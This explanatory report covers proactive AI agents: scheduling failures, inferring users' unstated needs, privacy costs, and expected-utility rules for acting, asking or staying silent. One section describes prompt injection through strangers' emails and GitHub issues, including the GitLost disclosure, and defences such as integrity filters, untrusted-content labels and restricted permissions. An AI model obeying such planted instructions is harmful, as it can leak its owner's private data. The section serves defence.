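If errors are independent, an agent with a 1% error rate has about a 38% chance of taking at least one wrong action on any given day and about a 97% chance in any given week. To average one wrong action a month, it would need an error rate of about 0.07%.

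The 1.8 in the last row is probably too optimistic, because the script removes the runs in which nothing had changed, and an agent has less opportunity to go wrong in those. If every wrong action came from the six runs the script lets through, the script would save seven eighths of the tokens but prevent none of the errors.

### Missed, stale and repeated runs

Missed runs are hard to notice because the owner sees nothing, just as when there is nothing to report. OpenClaw starts scheduled jobs only while its scheduling program is running, so a laptop with its lid closed misses them. Claude Code caps repository events per hour and drops the rest, so it loses events on the busiest days. If a routine's connection to GitHub expires, the routine skips its runs and turns itself off after 72 hours.

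One remedy is to make failures visible. OpenClaw's developers warn that a script that goes quiet when its check fails "looks healthy while broken", so it should report errors and timeouts as well as the change it monitors. Nous Research's *Cron Internals* sets the rule that every scheduled run either happens or leaves a log entry with the reason it was skipped. Another remedy is to give a task two triggers. For example, a nightly code review can pick up whatever the cap dropped during the day.

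A stale run is one that happens too late. If Marta's computer was off for three days, she doesn't want three morning summaries when it comes back on. OpenClaw combines timer signals that it missed while the computer slept, and after a restart it reschedules overdue agent jobs instead of running them all at once. Stale events can do more harm. Suppose the school sends a second email that moves the concert back to 6:00, and the agent handles the first email after the second. The calendar would end up wrong even though the agent had followed each email correctly. An action that matches an old message but contradicts a newer one is a sign that the agent acted on a stale event. The agent should look up the latest messages and the current calendar entry just before it changes anything.

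Duplicate runs leave clearer traces, such as two replies to the same email or two pull requests with the same fix. A list of processed message identifiers prevents duplicates caused by repeated notifications, but not those caused by crashes. If the harness crashes after the agent sends a reply but before recording it, the harness can't determine on restart whether the reply was sent. Sending it again could produce a duplicate, but skipping it could leave the email unanswered.

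Hermes moves a job's next due time forward before it starts the run, so a crash can't trigger the same run at every restart. OpenClaw records each attempt to send a message before sending it. If a crash interrupts a one-time job at that point, OpenClaw marks the delivery as unknown and leaves the owner to ask the recipient. This seems right for messages, where a person can check. OpenClaw has no such guarantee for other actions. For a payment, the best protection is on the receiving side, where many payment services accept a unique code with each order and ignore a second order with the same code.

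An agent can also trigger itself. For example, if a routine reviews every new pull request and submits its fixes as a new pull request, it starts another review. Two email agents can keep triggering each other with polite replies. The sign of such a loop is a steady stream of runs while no person is doing anything, each triggered by an agent's work.

Ignoring events that the agent caused would keep it from triggering itself in a loop, but this can be difficult to set up. Claude Code's routines act under the user's own GitHub name, so a filter that excludes that name also excludes the user's own work. The agent puts its changes on branches whose names start with "claude/" unless the prompt directs otherwise, so a filter that accepts only branches starting with, say, "feature/" would exclude them. A cap on runs or outputs is still a useful backstop. OpenClaw disables a job after repeated errors,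 but that would not stop a loop in which every run succeeds.

### How a stranger's message reaches the model

An email trigger lets anyone who has Marta's address start a run. Public software projects are even more open. GitHub's *Example* acknowledges that anyone can open an issue or pull request, and each one can start a run that the project pays for. At the 20,000 tokens assumed above, fifty issues from one stranger would cost more than a day of half-hourly checks.

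The larger problem is that the model receives the owner's instructions and the stranger's email in the same text, and it has no completely reliable way to tell which parts are instructions it should follow. A stranger can exploit this by writing instructions into the email, an attack known as prompt injection.

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) argues that agents of this kind are insecure by default because a single loop combines untrusted input, autonomous action, extensions and privileged access to the computer. The paper treats this as a software engineering problem, not a flaw in one product. That seems right, since GitHub's engineers describe much the same difficulty in *Under the hood* (2026). They write that agents in automated pipelines have to read untrusted input and make decisions without real-time supervision.

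With event triggers turned off, a planted instruction would still reach the model a few hours later, because Marta's two o'clock check and morning summary also read her inbox. But the stranger could no longer control when runs start or how many there are.

On 6 July 2026, Noma Security disclosed a weakness called GitLost in GitHub's own agent system, according to Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*. An issue in a public repository could steer an agent that had permission to read other repositories, including private ones, and to post public comments, so private material could have been made public. Noma's proof of concept shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would succeed or whether anyone had used it.

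Aident, which publishes advice on securing agents, attributes the danger to the combination of untrusted input, access to several repositories and a public place to write. A workflow missing even one of these would have been much safer. Aident suggests that owners let the agent read only the current repository, and only content from approved people, cut off its network access and limit it to a single comment.

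Security Arsenal (2026) published a rule for detecting such an attack from GitHub's logs. The rule raises an alert when an automated account reads a private repository within five minutes of someone opening a public issue. Legitimate automation that updates documentation across repositories can cause false alerts, and the agent has already read the private repository by the time an alert is raised.

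### Defences and their limits

The simplest defence is a list of approved senders. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes an elaborate version that GitHub offers, which grades content by its author and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it. Merged code ranks highest, followed by content from a repository's owners, members and collaborators, then other contributors, then people with no history there. The owner picks a minimum level. Software between the agent and GitHub removes everything below that level before it reaches the model, and GitHub logs the removals.

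GitHub's filter covers everything the agent reads from GitHub during the run, which makes it stronger than a filter that covers only the trigger. Claude Code's filters can restrict a routine to pull requests by certain authors, according to a guide by The Prompt Shelf, but when a trusted colleague starts a run, the agent may still read a stranger's comment on the same page.

Approved senders can pass on hostile text without knowing it. Marta's sister may forward a message she found funny, and criminals sometimes take over email accounts. GitHub counts everything in a private repository as approved, which would include a customer's complaint that an employee pasted into an issue. Some agents also have to read messages from strangers. An agent that sorts a project's incoming bug reports needs to see those from first-time users, because handling them is a large part of its job.

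For such agents, the harness can at least label the stranger's text as data. When another program starts a Claude Code routine and sends text with the request, the harness puts the text in a block marked as untrusted, with a instruction that the model not follow any instructions inside it unless the owner has told it to in the routine's saved prompt. An owner who wants the agent to use the text has to refer to it in that prompt, for example by asking the agent to investigate the alert in the block. The label also covers text sent by anyone who steals the password-like code that starts the routine.

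The label is only text, though, so it works only if the model respects it. A missing permission prevents a model from sending an email, but nothing in the harness prevents it from following an instruction in a labelled block. Companies therefore add a check on what the agent does next. In Claude Code, a separate model normally allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "a separate check before dots act". These checks can catch an attack that the label failed to stop, but a model that judges actions can also make mistakes.

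Narrower permissions work even when the model is fooled. In workflows that follow GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), the agent has read-only access and declares the operations it wants, such as adding a comment. A separate component with its own permissions carries them out, but blocks any kind of operation that the owner did not list in advance. ClawDocs' *Automation & Integrations*, a guide for OpenClaw users, recommends using an agent with restricted tools to read emails, issue titles and other outside text.

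Permissions should therefore depend on who started the run. When Marta messages her assistant, it may need access to her calendar and email, and permission to send messages. When an unknown sender's email starts the run, the assistant could be allowed only to read that email and write Marta a note. It then couldn't suggest an afternoon when Marta is free, which is a drawback if the sender is a new client. As a compromise, the assistant could read her calendar but show its draft reply only to Marta, so that nothing private is sent before she has reviewed it.

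Even a tightly limited agent can do some damage. An agent allowed to post only one comment can post a false one, and a note to Marta can contain a lie the stranger wanted her to believe. If she believes it and changes the calendar herself, the attack succeeds despite the agent's permission settings.

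## Inferring a need the user has not stated

At its two o'clock check, Marta's assistant found two conflicting calendar entries and guessed that she would want to know. Unrequested help always depends on a guess like this, and better guesses usually require the agent to record more about the user's life.

### From observations to a guess

An agent can observe a person through screenshots, messages, calendar entries, a microphone or a camera. The harness usually turns all of this into text. Speech recognition transcribes sound, and a model that accepts images describes what a screen or camera shows.

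*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes software that builds a "general user model", a list of plain-English statements about one person, each with a confidence score. The software keeps these statements, called propositions, separate from the observations they are based on. An observation is a factual record, such as a screenshot of a wedding invitation. From that screenshot, the software infers that the user has an invitation to a friend's wedding, with a confidence of 1.0 because the invitation is on the screen. It also infers that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, but with a confidence of only 0.4 because the user has never said so.

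For each new observation, a language model writes out its reasoning, then a proposition about the user, a confidence score and an estimate of how quickly the proposition will go out of date. "Is a Ph.D. student" stays true for years, but "is debugging a memory leak" may be false within hours. The software then looks up related propositions, and the model revises them. In the paper's example, the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing (confidence 6 out of 10) and later sends a recipe to a colleague during a meeting. The model then concludes with a confidence of 10 that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user, although two incidents are weak evidence for certainty and screenshots can't show whether someone is distracted.

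Guesses about attention and intention often go wrong like this, because the same behavior can have several explanations.

| What the agent observes | What it may infer | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody switches between a draft and a cooking video | Distraction | A planned break |
| Somebody looks at formal clothes, then at a bank balance | A need for a cheap suit | Shopping for a relative; paying a bill |
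| Marta's husband books a dentist during the concert | He forgot the concert | Marta is going alone |
| A speaker pauses in mid-sentence | A forgotten name or fact | A search for a tactful word |

Shaikh and colleagues store the reasoning and supporting observations with each proposition, so a user can trace a bad guess to its source and correct or delete it.

### Learning which offers people accept

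Most language-model research on unstated needs starts from *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which treats inferring them as a prediction problem. After each event on a user's computer, the agent either proposes a task or stays silent. It succeeds if the user accepts the proposal, or if it stays silent when the user needs no help.

ProactiveBench contains 233 events from real computer use for testing and 6,790 simulated events in coding, writing and daily life for training. The researchers recorded the real activity with software based on ActivityWatch, an open-source activity logger. The software captured keyboard and mouse input, clipboard contents, web pages and programming tools. They merged the raw logs into coherent segments, which a language model rewrote as ordinary descriptions. Training required far more events, so they had GPT-4o simulate users and their computers,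 with the recorded events as examples.

To find out which proposals people would accept, the researchers had nine language models propose tasks for each event and kept the five most similar proposals. Three annotators marked each proposal "accept" or "reject", or chose "reject all" if the events suggested no need for help, and the majority vote set the label. This produced 1,760 labeled entries. The researchers used 1,640 to train a judging model, a version of the small model LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 120 to test it.

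The judging model agreed with the annotators on 91.67% of the test entries, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. Its F1 score was 91.80%. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's acceptances that the annotators shared) with recall (the share of the annotators' acceptances that the model shared). GPT-4o, without this training, accepted 119 of the 120 entries and was right only about half the time, which suggests that untrained models judge unrequested help poorly because they approve nearly all of it.

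Lu and colleagues then used the judging model to grade agents on the 233 real events. Their false-alarm rate is the share of an agent's proposals that the judging model rejected.

| Agent | Recall | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 27.47% | 62.69% | 31.65% |
| GPT-4o | 98.11% | 51.85% | 64.60% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 98.86% | 61.84% | 55.06% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B after training | 99.06% | 50.24% | 66.25% |
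| Qwen2-7B | 98.02% | 56.00% | 60.74% |
| Qwen2-7B after training | 100.00% | 50.22% | 66.47% |

Training helped, but the best F1 score is less impressive than it looks, because an agent that made a proposal at every event and had half of them accepted would score about 67%. The trained Qwen model did almost exactly that. It missed no needs, but its accuracy was only 50.66%, which implies that it hardly ever stayed silent. Typical false alarms came when someone merely switched between programs.

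Two changes reduced the false alarms. When GPT-4o could offer up to three tasks at once, its false-alarm rate fell from 51.85% to 36.44%, though an offer now counted as accepted if any one of the three tasks was. When GPT-4o-mini could revise its proposal after feedback from the judging model, its false-alarm rate fell from 64.73% to 36.46%, mostly because it made fewer offers, and its recall fell from 100% to 55.45%. This second test also favored the agent, since the same model gave the feedback and graded the result.

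The annotators worked from a written record of events, so their labels show whether a need looks plausible to an outsider, and the user might have disagreed. The agents date from 2024, so their scores are little guide to how 2026 products perform, but other researchers have built on the method. *Beyond Reactivity* (2025) adds needs that an agent can find only by searching many documents, and *ProAgentBench* (2026) tests proactive help on real-world data.

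### Glasses, earphones and a personal profile

A computer log does not record what happens to the user away from the computer. *ContextAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extended the input to video from smart glasses, sound from earphones and phone notifications. In one example, the user reaches a bus stop just after the bus has left, and the agent looks up the next bus and checks whether the user needs another way to travel.

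ContextAgent turns the video and sound into text and adds a profile of the user's identity, preferences and past behavior. A language model then reasons about the situation, lists the tools to use and rates the need for help from 1 to 5. The agent acts if the rating is 3 or higher. A general-purpose vision model produced poor descriptions for this purpose. For example, it described a user tying a shoe on the floor but left out the gym and the exercise equipment, which were the best clues to what the user was doing. Showing the vision model examples of useful descriptions partly fixed the problem.

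The test set has 1,000 situations from nine areas of daily life. Annotators wrote 200 of them, and language models generated the rest for people to check. With LLaMA-3.1-8B as its language model, ContextAgent judged correctly whether to help in 87.4% of cases. It missed a need in 3.0% and offered unneeded help in 9.5%. The method of Lu and colleagues reached 67.6%, with unneeded help in 30.6%, but Yang and colleagues had only adapted its prompt, whereas they had trained ContextAgent for the task. A version trained on the situations alone, without the profile or the reasoning, is a fairer comparison and reached 81.3%. (These error rates are shares of all cases, so they are not comparable with the false-alarm rates in the table above.)

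Working out what help to give was harder. ContextAgent filled in the details of its tool calls correctly only 44.8% of the time. The test situations were also simpler than real life. Most were written descriptions, and a smaller set of 300 with real sensor data relied largely on stock video. Someone who wears smart glasses all day will spend hours needing no help, so even a low error rate could cause many interruptions.

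### Whether the person agrees with the guess

Shaikh and colleagues had 18 people each feed their last 200 emails into the system and rate a sample of its inferences about them. On average, participants judged 76% of the inferences correct, including all of those with the highest confidence.

The researchers also checked whether the confidence scores were realistic, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower is better. The email study scored 0.17, which the researchers described as good calibration, but giving every proposition a 76% chance would have scored about 0.18. In a second study, based on screenshots, 79% of propositions were correct, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from giving every proposition a 50% chance. Most of the error came from too little confidence in true statements. This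 is safer than too much confidence in false ones, but an agent that acts only on high scores would ignore many needs it had identified correctly.

The screenshot study tested an assistant called Gumbo, which watched five people's screens for five days and made no suggestions on the first. The participants rated 25% of its suggestions 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. One participant received a moving plan that took account of the budget, the roommate and the move-in date, although half the conversation with the roommate was not in English. Another 21% of suggestions were on the right track but poorly executed. Gumbo also suggested things that people were about to finish or had already done. Two of the five wanted to keep it. These results are encouraging, but they come from a very friendly audience. All five participants knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance, and one said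 they would never have installed Gumbo otherwise.

### When the agent cannot ask

*Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025) surveys agents that listen to people talk to one another and help without joining in. During a medical consultation, for example, such an agent might put relevant case histories on the doctor's tablet. It can't interrupt to ask what the doctor wants, so it has to infer this from the words and from cues such as hesitation or a change of tone. It can also look up earlier records to improve its guess without showing anybody a suggestion.

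The agent may listen continuously, only when a user presses a button, or under a rule such as "during scheduled meetings", or it may process only a recording uploaded afterwards. In an earlier experiment that the survey cites, a button led to one-fifth as many activations as continuous listening. Users get fewer suggestions this way, but they have to notice that they need help, and by then the useful part of the conversation may be over. A short rolling recording would capture that part, but it would also record people before anyone presses the button.

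Most assistants can ask the user questions, and some facts cannot be inferred because nothing in the record points to them. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied such preferences in *Ask Now, Use Later*. In their example, a user dislikes crowded or loud events but never mentions it. The agent handles several requests without asking, and later accepts an invitation to a crowded event while the user is offline.

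One benchmark has 20 simulated users with 284 hidden preferences in total. The agent first helps each user with everyday tasks and may ask questions as it does so. The user never volunteers a hidden preference but reveals it in reply to a suitable question. Then the user goes offline, and the agent faces new tasks that each depend on one of these preferences.

Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, got 15.0% to 23.7% of these later tasks right. When the researchers supplied the relevant preference, the same models got 82.5% to 96.7% right, so nearly all of the failure came from not having that information. Telling the models they could ask about lasting preferences changed little, and six of the eight still asked such a question in fewer than one session in six. Telling them to ask one per session led to more questions, but in the seven models that complied, only 6% to 10% of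 the questions matched a hidden preference. For every model, neither instruction closed more than 15.5% of the gap between its scores with and without the preference supplied.

The low starting scores partly reflect the study's design. Wu and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent usually got wrong when it wasn't given the user's preference, so real assistants will fail less often. They also counted a question as a miss if it fell outside the person's dozen or so hidden preferences, although a real user might have found it useful. The finding that asking more questions doesn't help much unless the questions are better seems more reliable.

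An agent that works unprompted should often ask its questions days before it needs the answers. If it waits until a run at three in the morning, it must either guess or delay the task, when the user could have answered in five seconds the previous afternoon. Asking makes most sense when the agent's records hold no evidence of what the user wants and the answer will affect many later runs. It also lets the user decide what to reveal. But frequent personal questions are tiresome, and Wu and colleagues warn that agents built to score well on tests of inferring unstated needs could pry.

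### Privacy as the price of inference

An agent that infers needs collects information in the background instead of asking the user those questions, and some people soon stop noticing. Two of Gumbo's five users sometimes forgot that it was recording their screens. One wondered at first whether to be careful about what they said, but stopped worrying after a day.

These agents also collect data about people who did not choose to use them. Gumbo's moving plan used messages from a roommate. In the email study, one participant was surprised that propositions named friends. An agent with a microphone or camera also records passers-by. Zhu and Callison-Burch cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents would be comfortable with an always-listening device of their own. Most current systems either record only if everybody consents, or record by default, so that people who object have to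 stay away. The survey lists filters that would leave out people who opt out as an open problem for research.

An agent can also infer sensitive facts by combining harmless observations. From screenshots of ordinary work, Gumbo's model concluded that one participant was unhappy with their job and that another might be under stress. Both participants agreed. A manager who obtained these conclusions would learn more, and much faster, than from a week of screenshots.

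Shaikh and colleagues included a filter to keep unwelcome material out of the user model. For each observation, a language model infers what kind of information it contains, whom it concerns and who would receive it, then compares this with how the user normally shares such information. The filter should let through an email about a conference and block a bank password. Participants in the email study still flagged 7 of 180 propositions as violations of their privacy. At that rate, about 4%, a system that wrote 100 propositions a day would store roughly four violations daily. One participant flagged three of the seven and traced a false proposition about their interests to a phishing email. A stranger's email can therefore distort a user model even if it contains no instructions for the agent.

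None of the propositions contained a credit card number, phone number or address, so the software Zhu and Callison-Burch recommend for removing such details would not have caught the violations. The filter also wrongly allowed inferences about sensitive topics because the user had discussed them with other people, but a user who tells a friend about an illness has not agreed to let software record it.

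### What it costs to collect less

Processing everything on the user's own device keeps the recordings away from the company that makes the assistant. For a narrow task, this may lose little accuracy. After training, ContextAgent's small models came within 1.5 percentage points of much larger models without that training at judging when to help. Broad user models are harder to run locally. Shaikh and colleagues want them to run on personal computers eventually, but their studies used models with about 70 billion parameters on the research team's servers. Even with local processing, the device may still record a roommate, and a court can order the owner to hand over the files.

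Limits on retention reduce what a thief or a court could obtain. One of the email experiments gives a rough idea of how they affect performance. A version of the system that could use only recent propositions was correct 73% of the time instead of 76%, a difference too small to be reliable. But its Brier score worsened from 0.17 to 0.36, and participants preferred its propositions less often. Relevant emails often arrive weeks apart, so a short memory seems to harm an agent's confidence estimates more than its accuracy. A sensible compromise would be to delete propositions sooner when the system estimates that they will go out of date quickly. Shaikh and colleagues' software uses those estimates only to rank propositions, and keeps even the ones it no longer rates as likely to be true. Deleting the screenshots but keeping the propositions would protect privacy less than it appears to, and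 users could no longer check where a proposition came from.

Users can also choose the sources. Each of OpenAI's dots works across the apps its user chooses to connect. Leaving out a source mainly makes the agent miss needs. Without the personal profile, ContextAgent's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 80.6%. Missed needs rose from 3.0% to 8.1% of cases, while unneeded help rose only from 9.5% to 11.2%. Leaving out a source is therefore a fairly safe way to use less data, since the user loses some help but gets few extra interruptions. Marta's assistant could do its two o'clock check with only her calendar, without using her screen or microphone.

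Data protection authorities addressed agents directly in 2026. In September, the Irish Data Protection Commission reviewed its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025 in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), including the rule of data minimization, under which an organization should collect only the personal data its purpose requires. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, added that the commission expects more cases involving agents. On 4 December, the commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that it had spent recent weeks in contact with several global technology companies about agents, other personalized tools and the training of related models. It is the lead EU regulator for those companies, so its view will matter well beyond Ireland.

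In October, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, advised users to set clear limits for agents, give them no permanent authorizations and review their memory and history, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026). This is good advice, but it conflicts with how people use these products, since an always-on assistant normally works from a permission its user gave once.

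Data protection law has a similar difficulty. In *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, Minssen argues that agents with open-ended goals undermine the assumptions behind consent and purpose limitation, the rule that an organization must collect data for a specific purpose. "Looking for ways to help" is hard to call a specific purpose, but Marta would understand what she was agreeing to if the purpose were "checking the family calendar for clashes." She could let that permission expire every three months, but if she forgot to renew it, her assistant would miss the next clash.

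## Deciding whether to act, ask or do nothing

Once Marta's assistant has guessed that she would want to know about Thursday's clash, it still has to decide whether to move the dentist's appointment, ask her first or do nothing.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set out a rule for deciding whether a program should act, ask or do nothing. The paper describes LookOut, a program that worked with Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar software. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to schedule something. If the probability was low, it did nothing. If it was higher, it asked whether the user wanted help, and if it was higher still, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit. Horvitz's rule sets the probabilities at which the program should switch from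 one response to the next.

### Four outcomes and a threshold

The simplest version of this decision leaves out asking. The agent either acts (A) or doesn't (¬A), and the user either has the goal that the action would serve (G) or doesn't (¬G). Each combination has a utility, u, which measures how good that outcome is for the user.

| | User has the goal | User does not have the goal |
|---|---|---|
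| Agent acts | u(A,G) | u(A,¬G) |
| Agent does nothing | u(¬A,G) | u(¬A,¬G) |

The agent can't see the goal, but it has some evidence, E, such as the words of an email. From this it estimates p(G|E), the probability that the user has the goal given that evidence, or p for short. The expected utility of each option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

- Acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)
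- Doing nothing: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

The agent should choose the option with the higher expected utility. Horvitz calls the probability at which they are equal p*. To find it, let B be the benefit of acting when the user has the goal, which is u(A,G) − u(¬A,G). Let C be the cost of acting when the user doesn't, which is u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G). The two options are equal when p × B = (1 − p) × C, so

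p* = C / (B + C)

The threshold is 50% if a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, and 80% if the harm is four times the benefit. Only this ratio matters, so harm and benefit can be measured in minutes just as well as on the scale from 0 to 1 that Horvitz uses.

An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold rises. It falls when the user is in a hurry, because missing a real need is then worse.

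### Adding the option to ask

Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, moving the appointment saves Marta 2 minutes if she wants it moved. If she doesn't, she loses 8 minutes calling the dentist to get the old time back. If the agent asks first, reading and answering the question takes her half a minute, so she saves 1.5 minutes if she wants the change and loses half a minute if she doesn't.

- Asking beats doing nothing when 1.5p > 0.5(1 − p), which means above 25%.
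- Acting beats doing nothing when 2p > 8(1 − p), which means above 80%.
- Acting beats asking when 2p − 8(1 − p) > 1.5p − 0.5(1 − p), which means above about 94%.

The next table gives the expected minutes saved at four levels of confidence.

| Probability that Marta wants the change | Act | Ask | Do nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −7.0 | −0.3 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 50% | −3.0 | 0.5 | 0 | Ask |
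| 85% | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | Ask |
| 97% | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0 | Act |

The 80% threshold matters only if the assistant has no way to ask. An assistant that is 90% sure should still ask, because skipping the question would save half a minute if the assistant is right and lose 7.5 minutes if it is wrong.

Making an action easy to undo changes these numbers a great deal. If Marta could reverse a wrong move in 1 minute instead of 8, acting would be better than asking above 50%. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it limited the harm from mistakes by displaying the most likely week and leaving the rest to the user.

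Urgency is a good reason to ask even when the agent is less sure that the user wants something done, but it justifies acting without asking only if the user is unlikely to answer in time. Suppose Marta would lose 6 minutes if she wanted the appointment moved and the agent did nothing. Asking would then be better than doing nothing if the probability that she wants it moved is above about 6%. Acting would still be better than asking only above 94%, because the time lost by doing nothing doesn't affect the choice between acting and asking.

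### When few events matter

Most events in Marta's inbox and calendar need no help from her assistant. Suppose it sees 200 events a day and 4 of them need help. It detects 90% of those, or 3.6 a day on average, and wrongly intervenes on 5% of the other 196, which makes 9.8 false alarms. Only 3.6 of its 13.4 daily interventions, about 27%, are correct. Lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% raises that share to about 65%.

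The last two columns of this table apply the minutes from Marta's example to every intervention.

| Wrong firings | False alarms a day | Interventions that are right | Minutes saved a day by asking | Minutes saved a day by acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.8 | 27% | 0.5 | −71.2 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 65% | 4.4 | −8.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 95% | 5.3 | 5.6 |

At a wrong-firing rate of 5%, the assistant would ask Marta roughly 13 questions a day to save her a total of 30 seconds. If it acted each time instead, she would lose more than an hour.

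A test with too many needs would hide this problem. If half of the 200 events called for help, the same detector would be right in 95% of its interventions. Needs were also far more common in the test by Lu and colleagues than in Marta's day. Overall accuracy is misleading too, because the detector with 5% wrong firings classifies 95% of Marta's events correctly, but an agent that never did anything would score 98%. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to first state how common needs are in their data, and to report false interventions per hour.

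### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Microsoft's Office Assistant, best known as the paperclip Clippy, is the usual example of unrequested help gone wrong. It grew out of Lumière, a research project that Horvitz worked on from 1993, and people sometimes conclude from its failure that the research failed too.

*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes early studies in which human experts played the part of the software. The researchers gave people tasks in the spreadsheet program Excel and told them that an experimental help system would occasionally offer advice. Experts in another room watched each user's screen and typed the advice. They could often work out what a user was trying to do, but they were usually unsure. Users took even bad advice seriously and started experimenting with the feature it mentioned. The expert then took this as a sign of a correct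 guess and continued with the same bad advice. With practice, the experts offered advice more cautiously and worded it conditionally.

The Excel prototype covered about 40 kinds of problem. It used a Bayesian network, a model of how hidden causes affect the probability of things software can observe. A user who searches several menus, selects the whole spreadsheet and then pauses may well want help, though a pause can also mean the user was distracted. The prototype factored in the user's skill and gave less weight to older actions. It estimated what the user needed and, separately, how likely the user was to want help at that moment.

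If this second probability passed a threshold, the prototype offered help in a small window. Users could change the threshold with a slider that the researchers called a "volume control". If the user ignored the window, it disappeared with a brief apology, and the prototype didn't offer help again until its estimate of the likely topics changed.

The Office Assistant that shipped in January 1997 covered thousands of possible goals in each program, but it kept no lasting user profile, ignored the user's skill and considered only a few recent actions. It also lacked the prototype's component for deciding when to interrupt, and the Bayesian analysis ran only when a user asked for help. Horvitz recalls in *Lumiere Project*, a web page about the research, that the Office team used fairly simple rules to offer unrequested tips, and that the researchers had worried the tips would distract people.

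The belief that Bayesian AI made the paperclip interrupt people therefore seems to be folklore. Horvitz has a stake in this account, but the 1998 paper already recorded the omission while the researchers were still working closely with the Office division.

Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, gives the other side in the memoir *Hardcore Software*. Sinofsky says that "really the mistake" was offering to help with a letter whenever somebody typed "Dear", a name and a return. Users who accepted got a complicated series of options, most of which they never used. Sinofsky also thinks the AI of the 1990s couldn't judge well enough when to step in, because Office had too many commands. The researcher later blamed the failure on Microsoft using too little of the research, which hurt Sinofsky. Neither account reports a trial of the full prototype with ordinary Office users. The paperclip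 is poor evidence against the expected-utility rule because it didn't use the rule, but nobody has shown that it would have succeeded if it had.

Clifford Nass, a Stanford professor whose research had influenced the design, also criticized the letter offer. In *How I Made Clippy Lovable* (2010), he complained that the assistant repeated it no matter how often a user refused. Luke Swartz interviewed Word users and ran an experiment for a Stanford thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*. According to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, Swartz considered the letter offer the assistant's main fault and concluded that users should feel in control of the program. Some users found the paperclip helpful and even entertaining.

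In Horvitz's terms, the letter offer didn't distinguish between two goals, writing a letter and getting help with it. "Dear" is strong evidence of the first but only weak evidence of the second. Each refusal should have further lowered the estimated probability that the person wanted help, but a fixed rule can't account for refusals.

Timing was probably not the only problem. Swartz found that an assistant's appearance and the labels people give it also affect how they react to it. Nass showed 25 users a version of the assistant that asked whether its advice had helped and, if not, urged them to email a complaint to Microsoft. They loved it, although its advice was no better. But a joke that works in a short demonstration might not stay funny over months of office work. Sinofsky likewise remembers more praise in early testing than most people would believe, perhaps because a short test can't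 show how people react to repeated offers to help with a letter.

### The rule in current research

The survey *When Should the Agent Speak?* (An, 2026) is organized around the same comparison of expected benefit and expected interruption cost. It describes two groups of researchers who rarely cite each other. From 1999 to 2017, one group modeled interruption cost rigorously, but its software could do little for the user after interrupting. Since 2024, the other group has had capable agents but has accounted for interruption cost only piecemeal, for example with a penalty for false alarms or a measure of mental effort.

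This criticism is partly out of date. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) traces its question back to Horvitz and lists several recent agents that explicitly decide whether to speak. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies essentially the 1999 rule. Its agent intervenes only when the probability that the user will accept help exceeds a threshold based on how harmful missed help and false alarms are, and it reserves slow, compute-heavy reasoning for doubtful cases. *PRISM* reports fewer false alarms than simpler designs, including one with a fixed threshold, when each catches the same share of needs.

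An's argument about measurement is better supported. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) notes that most evaluations score only whether the agent completed the task, and that those which consider the user's burden usually just cap or count the questions. A formula that includes this burden still relies on an assumption if nobody has measured it. An contrasts this with mobile health research, where an app can randomize when it sends a prompt and researchers can check the effect on an outcome they have already validated. General-purpose assistance has no such agreed outcome.

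Tang and colleagues give the most complete account of this decision. Their agent can stay silent, ask, assist with something the user can reject (such as a draft), or act. It weighs the immediate and long-term benefits of each option against the burden of interruptions and questions, the harm from mistakes, and the loss of privacy. They present this as a way to analyze agents and don't assume that existing ones make this calculation.

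Their framework includes Horvitz's rule as a special case when the set of options is fixed. Each option's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against the probability of a need, and the agent should choose the option with the highest line at the probability it estimates. In Marta's example, the lines for acting and doing nothing cross at 80%, where the line for asking is above both. Better help raises the line for acting or assisting, so an agent also has to estimate how good its help would be, because even a 90% likely need doesn't justify a useless suggestion.

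The framework treats permission as a hard limit. If it instead weighed a lack of permission against an action's benefits, a large enough benefit could justify an action the user had forbidden. When Marta's assistant doesn't know whether it may move appointments, it can ask for permission but can't move one.

It also gives waiting a value, because the agent can still intervene later with better evidence. Suppose the assistant is 50% sure that Marta needs help with the clash, but expects that by six o'clock her husband will either have moved the appointment or clearly not noticed the problem. Asking now is worth half a minute on average. Waiting is worth 1.5 minutes in the half of cases where she still needs help, or 0.75 minutes on average, less any loss from the delay. If the delay would lose her less than half a minute in those cases, waiting is better and the simple rule would make the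 assistant ask too early.

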